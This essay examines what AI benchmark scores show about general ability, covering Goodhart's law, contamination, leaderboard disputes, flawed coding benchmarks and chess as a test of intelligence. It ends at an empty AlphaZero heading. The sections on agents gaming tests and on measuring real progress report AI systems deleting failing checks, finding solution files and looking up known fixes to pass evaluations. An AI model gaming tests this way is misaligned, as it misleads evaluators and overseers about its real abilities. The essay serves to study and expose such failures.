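# What high benchmark scores show about general AI capability: chess, simple games and Goodhart's law

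## What does a benchmark score claim about an AI system?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers choose between models partly on those scores. Regulators use them too. Anka Reuel points out in the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model carries systemic risk. Developers of models that carry this risk have extra obligations.

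A benchmark score is usually the percentage of right answers. People often conclude from it that the system can reason, or that it is generally intelligent. In the classic case, people long took strong chess as a sign of a powerful mind, but the training method behind superhuman chess programs does badly at Nim, a game of taking matchsticks from heaps. To judge how well a score supports a conclusion about general ability, a reader needs a few terms, most of which come from the testing of people.

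### What a test consists of

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. It uses GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, to show how the parts of a benchmark fit together. The task is to give short answers to the problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with a stored answer. Together, the task and scoring rule stand in for "multi-step mathematical reasoning". This is the construct, the ability that the test's makers want to measure but that nobody can observe directly, so it has to be inferred from the answers.

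Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. If a model could get most of GSM8K right by multiplying the last two numbers in each problem, the test would have low construct validity for reasoning, even if its makers had checked the answers carefully. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things like personality, and they have more than one theory of it.

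A capability is something a system can do reliably across a range of tasks. A model has the capability to add whole numbers if it adds them correctly regardless of the numbers or the wording of the question. Its score on fifty particular sums is evidence about that capability, and the strength of the evidence depends on which sums the test includes.

Evaluators always test a model through a harness, the software that sets its prompts, memory, tools and limits. In chess, the harness determines whether the model gets a picture of the board or only a list of the moves so far, and what happens when it proposes an illegal move. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testing a model with a poorly suited prompt gives evaluators little information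 about what it could do with a better one. The paper adds that the same underlying model may have materially different capabilities depending on which provider serves it. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a low score may come from the harness.

### Elo ratings

Games have no answer key, so players get a rating instead of a percentage. The usual one is the Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess: a number for playing strength that the organisers of a competition compute from wins and losses. For a player A with rating Ra who meets a player B with rating Rb, A's expected score in one game is

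E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take A at 1800 and B at 1600. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5; ten to that power is about 0.316; and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. Over a hundred games A should collect some 76 points, which might mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. The 400 is a convention. It makes a gap of 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one.

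After each game, the rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a constant of 20, A gains about 5 points for beating B and loses about 15 for losing. Ratings settle when actual scores match expected scores on average.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating in a pool of players would leave the predictions unchanged, so a rating has meaning only within the pool where the player earned it. For example, two chess clubs, one of beginners and one of masters, might each start their members at 1500 and never play each other. Within each club, the winner of a game gains as many points as the loser drops, so both averages stay at 1500. The best beginner could reach 1800 while an average master stays at 1500, even though the master would win nearly every game between them. Only games between the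 clubs could put their members on the same scale.

A rating that a program earned against other programs is on a different scale from one earned against people on a website, even though both are four-digit numbers. Some leaderboards also compute Elo-style ratings for chatbots from users' votes between pairs of answers, and a 1500 there isn't comparable to a 1500 in chess. Ratings also don't measure the ability of the pool of players as a whole. If every member of a club became equally worse at chess overnight, their ratings would not change.

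### From a score to general ability

Getting from a high score to the conclusion that a system is broadly capable takes four claims:

1. The system got these items right.
2. It would get similar items right.
3. It has the ability that gives the test its name.
4. It has broad ability, well beyond that one.

Each claim goes further beyond what was tested than the one before it, and people move from one to the next without noticing. Reuel's example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% and presented this as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. A user might take the same score as a sign that Claude can write a research paper, or that it can help with high-school homework, which are very different claims. Reuel doubts even Anthropic's claim, because the test has only multiple-choice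 questions, covers three fields and may not involve reasoning at all. This criticism of the inference seems right, but it doesn't show that the model reasons badly, only that a score of 87% on GPQA isn't enough to tell how well it reasons.

An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a benchmark called Errands has 200 puzzles. Each lists the closing times of four shops and the walking times between them, and the solver must find the only order that reaches every shop before it closes. The benchmark's makers call it a test of planning, and a model scores 90% on it.

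The model may have scored 90% without solving the puzzles. This could happen if the grading program gave a mark whenever the right order appeared anywhere in the response, and the model had learned to print all 24 possible orders until it ran out of space. The claim that the system got the items right would then be false. Real tests have similar defects. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists models that removed failing checks from a programming task or found solution files in the testing environment.

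Suppose the makers repair the grader, and the model still gets 180 of the puzzles right with one answer to each. But the puzzles had been on a public website for a year, and the model's training data included them with their answers, a problem that evaluators call contamination. When the makers generate 200 new puzzles by the same recipe, the model gets 55% right. Its first score is accurate for the original puzzles but overstates how well it does on similar ones.

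Even without contamination, chance can separate these two claims. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of questions like them. A simple estimate of the error in generalized accuracy is the standard deviation of the item results divided by the square root of the number of items. For a model that gets 90% of 200 puzzles right, that is 0.3/√200, or about 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without a detectable difference in generalized accuracy. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to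 compare results. The interval also assumes that the items resemble a random draw from the larger population, but more than a quarter of the reviewed benchmarks included at least some items because they were easy to get.

Suppose next that the puzzles are new to the model and it scores 90% on fresh ones as well, but the makers' recipe only produces puzzles that can be solved by visiting the shops in order of closing time. The model just sorts the four closing times. It fails on puzzles where that order involves so much walking that there is too little time to reach the last shop before it shuts. So it can solve similar puzzles, if "similar" means puzzles from the same recipe, but it can't plan. Whether Errands measures planning is a question of construct validity, and more trials on the same kind of puzzle won't answer it. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of articles presented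 evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

Finally, suppose the model can plan errands well, even in awkward puzzles. It may still be very bad at summarising a contract or noticing that a customer has changed her mind, because the test measured only errand planning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, called the capabilities of leading systems "jagged" because they excelled on difficult benchmarks but failed at some basic tasks. Inferring many abilities from one is safer with people than it might seem, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers need data on AI systems to find out whether they follow the same pattern, and can't assume it from human test results.

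The published score was 90% in every version of the story, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which version is true. To find out, someone has to read the responses, write new items, vary the kind of item, or give the system different tests.

### Goodhart's law

One common way for a score to stop reflecting an ability is known as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, who was an economist at the Bank of England, describes the law's origin in his professional memoir, *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997). In 1970 he and his colleagues estimated a formula for how much money people and firms would want to hold, given incomes and interest rates. The formula looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending. The Bank reasoned that if the demand for money was predictable and responded to interest rates, then interest rates alone could keep it in check.

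The controls ended in 1971, and in 1972 and 1973 the broad money supply grew far faster than the formula predicted. Goodhart attributed much of this to the change of policy itself. Banks could now compete for deposits, and they offered such high rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing what they borrowed. The formula for a narrower definition of money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, remained accurate. Similar formulas became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, and the one for the central bank's preferred indicator almost always failed worst.

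Goodhart wrote his law as what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Australia in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

The best-known version of Goodhart's law came later, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). She wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was drawing on a 1996 book chapter by Keith Hoskin, which has a similar sentence. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everybody expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them.

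In Goodhart's wording, a relation between two quantities collapses. The Bank could still count the money supply, but that count was no longer linked to incomes and interest rates. In Strathern's wording, the measure itself ceases to be good, and the setting moves from a central bank steering an economy to institutions and people under assessment. Her version is also more absolute, because Goodhart wrote only that the relation "will tend to" collapse.

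The older wording of Goodhart's law fits benchmarks more exactly than the newer one, though the newer one is easier to remember. For benchmarks, the regularity is that systems with higher scores have more of the ability, and the pressure comes from developers who train and select models for the score. But a developer can also raise a score on addition by making the model better at adding, and the score is then still a good measure even though it has become a target. The words "tend to" in the older wording allow for this. Manheim and Garrabrant also allow for it, since they describe a metric that helps to improve a system until people push it too far, and they sort such failures into four kinds.

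The law also applies only if the regularity was real in the first place. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, less precisely, births a year or so later. This correlation is real, but if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation would disappear.

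Many tests mislead even though nobody has gamed them. The AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. AI researchers later adopted these problems as a benchmark. Bean and colleagues observe that results on such problems would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggled at the time of their review. Gaming did not cause this gap, because the contest was never designed to test arithmetic with large numbers.

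The remedy depends on why the score is misleading. If developers have trained on a benchmark's questions, testing the system on new, secret questions will expose the inflated score. But a new, secret set of AIME problems would have the same convenient numbers as the old one, so somebody would have to write a different kind of problem. The same is true of the Errands puzzles that can be solved by sorting by closing time. Scores on them would have been misleading from the day of publication, before any developer had trained on them.

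## How can a score rise without the capability it stands for?

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four kinds of Goodhart failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each can break the link between a score and the capability it stands for, and several can affect the same score at once.

### Picking the highest score

Regressional Goodhart needs no cheating and no mistakes. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure as the goal plus random noise, which for a benchmark becomes

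score = capability + test-specific part

The test-specific part of a score comes from anything that affects the model's result on this test but wouldn't affect it on another test of the same ability, such as lucky guesses, a familiar answer format or several questions on a topic the model happens to know. A model with a very high score probably has both high capability and a large test-specific part, because both raise the score. Anyone who chooses models by score is therefore selecting partly for the test-specific part, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any inexact measure.

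The size of the effect depends on how much each part varies. Suppose that across many models both parts have a standard deviation of 10 points, follow a bell curve and are independent of each other. The variances add, so the score has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200, and half of it comes from capability. A model that scores 20 points above average then has an expected capability of

20 × 100 / (100 + 100) = 10

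points above average. If the test-specific part had a standard deviation of only 5 points, capability would account for 100/125 of the variance, and the same model would be an expected 16 points above average.

A customer who buys the top scorer still gets a much better model than average. Among a hundred models of the first kind, the highest score on a typical test will be about 35 points above average, and the model that earned it will be about 18 points above average in capability. The most capable of the hundred will be about 25 points above average, so the customer gets a model about 7 points less capable than the best one because they can't see capability directly.

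*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats this as the easiest kind of Goodhart failure to beat, because anyone who knows the two spreads can discount the score as described above. Evaluators don't know the spreads exactly, but they can estimate them by giving the same models a second test of the same ability.

Luck also raises a score when a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will be about 3 points too high. With two versions the excess is about 1 point, and with fifty it is about 4.5.

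### Private tests on a public leaderboard

This practice led to a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which relates ratings to winning odds as Elo does but fits all the results together. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models under aliases. They found 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. A developer could test many variants and publish the score of only one.

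Singh and colleagues agree with LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, that choosing the best of several noisy scores gives a score that is too high, but they disagree about how large the gain is. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, and their paper reports a gain of roughly 100 points for ten variants in one passage and roughly 50 points for twenty in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers picked arbitrarily, and estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

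The researchers' live experiment gives a better idea of the noise than the simulation does. In March 2025 they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy received a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap. Each interval extends about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. But a developer that can publish only the higher rating still benefits from that noise. If these are 95% intervals, the noise has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would be rated about 22 points too high. LMArena's estimate implies noise of only about 5 points. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how many votes each variant collects before the developer chooses.

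Votes cast after release dilute this kind of error because they don't depend on the luck that got a variant chosen. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 votes had come in after release.

Choosing the best of several variants is harder to judge when the variants really differ. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A gap that large is less likely to be noise. LMArena argues that the purpose of a good benchmark is to help developers find their best model. That seems fair if the aim is to please Arena voters, but the version they prefer may not be better at programming or medicine. Testing many variants also favours the developers who do it most, since one with weaker models on average can overtake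 a rival that submits only one. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory doing so. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard.

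### Beyond the range where the link held

Extremal Goodhart occurs when people rely on a correlation far outside the range of cases where it was observed, and it no longer holds. One example from Manheim and Garrabrant is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Its readings may predict storm damage well in ordinary weather but badly in a hurricane. Chess engines are a similar case, because people had learned what chess skill correlates with by watching human players.

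Selection for a high score can push a system into such a region. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses when this does real harm, again treating the score as the sum of a goal and an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the effect is weak, and higher scores still go with more of the goal, though the goal rises less than the score. The result changes if the errors follow a power law, in which enormous values are rare but not negligible, and have a thicker tail than the goal. Among the top scores, a higher score then tends to go with *less* of the goal, because enormous scores usually come from enormous errors. Benchmark percentages stop at 100, so the result doesn't carry over exactly. But if most models gain a few points from the test-specific part and a handful gain sixty by memorising answers, the handful will take most of the top places.

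A benchmark can also behave like the wind gauge when scores approach its maximum, and SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case. It contains 500 software repair tasks from 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before somebody fixed it, and hidden tests check the model's repair. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from an older one, with three engineers reviewing each problem to remove faulty tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

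The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't require. One task, for example, failed any repair that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that weren't in the description.

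These percentages apply only to tasks that o3 found hard, so they don't mean that most of the benchmark was faulty. About 82 tasks were flawed, or 16.4% of the whole set, so a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. That is a rough ceiling on honest scores, because to go higher a model would mainly have to meet requirements it was never told about.

Some models could solve benchmark tasks because they had seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning included an option that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem description for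 some tasks.

A rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified would have been hard to get without better programming, but a rise from 80% to 85% could come largely from exposure to the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Training on the test

Memorised fixes are also an example of causal Goodhart, in which acting on a measure breaks its link to what it stands for. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes grades. High grades had gone with learning, but raising a grade by hand adds no learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are longer. A developer who trains a model to write longer answers will get length without the information.

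Some training for a test raises ability along with the score. Training on problems similar to the test's may raise ability a little and the score more, and training on the test's own questions and answers can raise the score while adding very little ability.

Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. When that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks showed limited benefits. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 items and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen in live voting. That is a sound objection to using the number to estimate leaderboard gains, but the experiment still shows that training on test-like data can raise a score much more than it improves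 performance on other tasks.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much training on exact copies of test questions can raise a score. The researchers trained one copy of a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. Although it had seen every question three times, the contaminated copy averaged only 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the clean one. On a 2025 mathematics contest it scored 40%, against 21.7% for the clean copy, but on another contest both scored 77.5%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so contamination produced more than half the gain that came from using far more clean data.

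Much smaller amounts of contamination can matter too. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested small models, with up to 344 million parameters, on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Researchers can estimate how a model's error will fall with more training, and the lowest error it should be able to reach without seeing the test. A single copy of the test in the training data took models below that minimum. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. Leading models are far larger and may generalise from the test problems instead of only memorising them, so these results can't be applied to them directly.

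Outsiders usually can't inspect a developer's training data, so they have to look for contamination by changing the test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems, and called the new set GSM1k. A drop on GSM1k would mean little if its problems were harder, so the researchers compared the difficulty of the two sets. Human solvers given 15 minutes finished an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Other people tried to pick the one new problem out of a set of five and were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Two language models from before GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets.

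Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and some families of models, such as Microsoft's Phi, showed a gap at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original test tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorisation. The leading models of the time barely dropped. The researchers lean towards the explanation that a strong enough model learns to solve the problems even if it has also seen the answers. The developers of the leading models may instead have filtered their data better, but Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

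Even the models with large gaps could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new set but still solved more than half of it, so contamination accounted for only part of its original score.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times, which gave 50 versions of the test. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the altered ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. For GPT-4o, though, the drop was negligible.

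The researchers also stressed how much scores varied between versions, with a gap of more than 12 points between the best and worst results of one model, Gemma2-9B. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone could produce it. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such tests would typically be 18 points apart. The drop from the originals is better evidence, but all 25 models faced the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their altered copies, most models would score lower on the copies even without contamination.

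In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. This could happen even without contamination. A model that had only seen problems in which every number mattered might have learned to use every number, much as a solver of the Errands puzzles could learn to sort by closing time. The researchers suggested that language models of 2024 lacked genuine logical reasoning. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell only slightly when the names and numbers were changed, which fits poorly with that conclusion, at least as a claim about all models.

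More recent tests of this kind show larger gaps. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) compares scores on 89 programming tasks with scores on versions that have slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops may overstate the effect of familiarity, because a changed task can also be harder, and the comparison lacks a check on difficulty like GSM1k's timed human solvers.

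The researchers also checked whether models' output contained rules that appear only in the hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and sets no limits on the voices' ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges that the hidden tests enforce. It listed at least one such rule in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the previous Kimi model. Some of these cases may not be leaks, because a model could guess some rules from convention, such as the usual ranges of choir voices.

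The researchers also tested four base models, which have been through the first, largest stage of training but not the later stages that make them into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after the answer. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test, in order and with the stored answers, which guessing can't explain. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, including a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

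To see how much this mattered, the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong. Across 20 benchmarks, two models lost about 1.5 points or less, a third lost 5 points, and ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping from first of the four to last. This adjustment is too harsh, because a model may also be able to solve a problem it remembers. ERNIE's score on GSM8K fell from 91% to 17%, and its real ability is probably somewhere in between. But the method detects only word-for-word copies, so it misses items that a model has memorised loosely.

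### Agents that game the test

In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with its own aims exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A developer that publishes only its best variant resembles the breeders. AI agents, which carry out long tasks using tools, can also exploit the measures used to test them. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this possibility out of its results because its models were too weak to attempt such exploitation.

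*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks by a group at the University of California, Berkeley. The group built an automated agent, BenchJack, solely to get the highest score without doing the tasks. It could use only the information and actions available to a model in an ordinary test. BenchJack scored close to 100% on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task, and below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench. It reported 219 separate flaws. The most damaging were in the design of the test as a whole, where one flaw could make nearly every task worthless.

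Repairing the tests was harder than finding the flaws. After one round of repairs, the original trick almost always stopped working, but a fresh search found new ones. The repair reduced the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues repeated the search and repair three times on the four better-designed benchmarks and reduced the vulnerable share to under 10%, and to zero on two, WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified was among the benchmarks that remained highly vulnerable after the first repair. The researchers conclude that some designs can't be fixed without rebuilding the test.

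The audit measures how high a score could go with no ability at all. It doesn't show that any published score was reached that way, because the researchers had told their agent to look for exploits. Showing that requires examining ordinary test runs. Wang and colleagues cite the evaluator METR's observation that two 2025 models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gamed the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs without being told to. They also cite a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied existing fixes for about a quarter of its correct answers.

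### How much of the progress is real?

The history of SWE-Bench Pro allows a rough comparison between false gains and real ones. OpenAI recommended this harder test when it gave up SWE-bench Verified. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

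Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* measured how much agents gained on the same tasks by looking up existing fixes. Jain writes for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own models. An automated reviewer read the runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that in 63% of its successes the model had found the known fix instead of working it out. When Jain's team blocked access to the fixes, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The results did not simply favor Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, which fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

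A high rate of cheating needn't mean an equally large false gain. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes came from looking up the fix, those successes made up about 55 of its 87 points. Yet it lost only 14 points when it could no longer look anything up, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks unaided. The false gain may be even smaller than 14 points, because the stricter set-up also blocked ordinary web pages that a programmer might legitimately consult.

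The two audits are also fairly consistent with each other. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 87.1% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 17% of the test. When the model had no access to the fixes, its score dropped to 73.0%, close to the 70% of tasks that are not broken by OpenAI's estimate. Part of this match may be coincidence, since some broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete repairs can pass.

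None of this comes close to explaining a rise of 57 points. Even if the top score were inflated by 20.7 points, the largest gap Jain found, and the starting score were not inflated at all, a rise of about 36 points would remain. Faulty tasks make the exact figure uncertain, but programming ability clearly rose a great deal in those eight months.

Smaller differences in score are much less reliable. On a related test that uses several programming languages, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 under the usual conditions, but only 6.0 points higher when the models could not look up the fixes. More than half of the apparent progress came from Opus 4.8 looking up answers, which Opus 4.6 hardly did. The amount by which scores were inflated also varied between developers. Composer 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both scored about 79% under the usual conditions, but GPT-5.4 led by 3.6 points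 in the stricter version.

The age of a test matters for the same reason. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once models have solved or seen most of a benchmark, much of the remaining information comes from the few items that are still hard and that no model has seen in training. A three-point lead on a new, unpublished test may therefore be better evidence of ability than a ten-point lead on an old public one.

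## Why was chess taken as a sign of general intelligence?

For about forty years, chess was the best-known test of machine intelligence. In *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, Newell and Simon (1964) attributed this to the game's reputation in the West as "a pure contest of intellect". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, had themselves helped to argue for chess as a test.

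### The case for chess

In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Hackett quotes the line in *The biggest mistake in AI research* as an early example of the trouble Goodhart's law causes in AI.

Their hope made sense given the size of the game. Newell and Simon estimated that a player has about 30 moves to choose from in each position and that a game lasts about 80 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). That gives 30^80, or roughly 10^118, possible games. No machine could play through them all, so a program would have to pick out the few lines worth examining, as good human players do. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had studied transcripts of players analysing a position, and Newell and Simon found no evidence that a player considers more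 than about a hundred positions in fifteen minutes.

Picking the right hundred seemed to require a range of mental abilities. In 1973 Newell listed planning, evaluation, perception, memory and several kinds of learning. People use these abilities for much besides chess, so a machine that had them ought to be good at other things too. François Chollet later used Newell's passage against this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

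Some early programs fitted this picture. One program that looked for forced checkmates found a win eight moves deep after examining only 52 branches. It did this mainly by first trying the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies, which sounds like something a thoughtful player might do.

But Newell's list describes how people play chess, and nobody had shown that this was the only way to play it well. Newell, Shaw and Simon acknowledged in their 1958 paper that somebody might have found a trick, as different from human thinking as the wheel is from the leg, that played excellent chess and explained nothing about the mind, though they saw no sign of one. Their claim was therefore partly a prediction about how engineers would solve chess.

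The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a bolder prediction in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Newell and his colleagues had expected researchers to learn about human thought by building a chess machine, whereas Hofstadter expected the machine itself to be generally intelligent.

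### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. It won by combining enormous speed with a great deal of chess knowledge that people had put in by hand. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe how they built the computer.

Deep Blue chose its moves by searching. It listed its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function gave each final position a number, and the program worked backwards from these numbers, assuming the opponent would choose the reply that was worst for Deep Blue. Suppose move A allows two replies, which lead to positions worth +5 and −3, while the replies to move B lead to +1 and +2. Move A is worth −3 and move B is worth +1, so the program plays B. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this scheme in 1948.

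Deep Blue was new mainly in its scale. It had 480 chips designed only for chess. On its longer searches in the 1997 match, it averaged 126 million positions a second, or more than 20 billion in three minutes. In that time it could typically look about 12 half-moves ahead in every line, and much further in lines full of threats and forced replies. Because it could examine so many positions, it didn't need a person's skill at choosing a hundred to consider.

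The evaluation function added up values for about 8,000 patterns on the board, most of which people had created or tuned by hand. One group concerned rooks, which are stronger on an open column, where no pawns are in the way. If the pawn in the way could capture an enemy pawn, the rook still got about half the credit for an open column. According to Campbell and colleagues, this rule was critical in the second game of the match. The aim was to include every evaluation term found in chess books, according to a presentation of the chip at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers.

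Deep Blue also had a hand-made book of about 4,000 opening positions, mostly the work of the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. In positions outside the book, the program gave bonuses to moves that had done well in a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. It could also look up whether a position with five or fewer pieces was lost.

Deep Blue improved between its two matches with Kasparov because its engineers, rather than the program, learned from experience. An earlier version lost the first match, in February 1996, by 4 points to 2. The team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the next year on the evaluation function. They raised its number of patterns from about 6,400 to more than 8,000, often in response to a particular mistake in the Kasparov games or in practice games against Benjamin.

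Davis's review, written after the first match, lists simple questions about chess that Deep Blue could not answer, since it could only produce an excellent next move. They include "What is checkmate?" and whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one (it can't, because bishops move diagonally).

Davis concluded that Hofstadter's prediction had failed, but that Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, finding the program's weaknesses and exploiting them, which Deep Blue could not do. Davis added that this point would stand even if a later program beat human players. If so, it is no longer a claim about what chess results show. Hofstadter also came to think that the result meant little. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, an extract from a profile, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess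 and asks, "so what?" He learned nothing from it about how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

### AlphaZero

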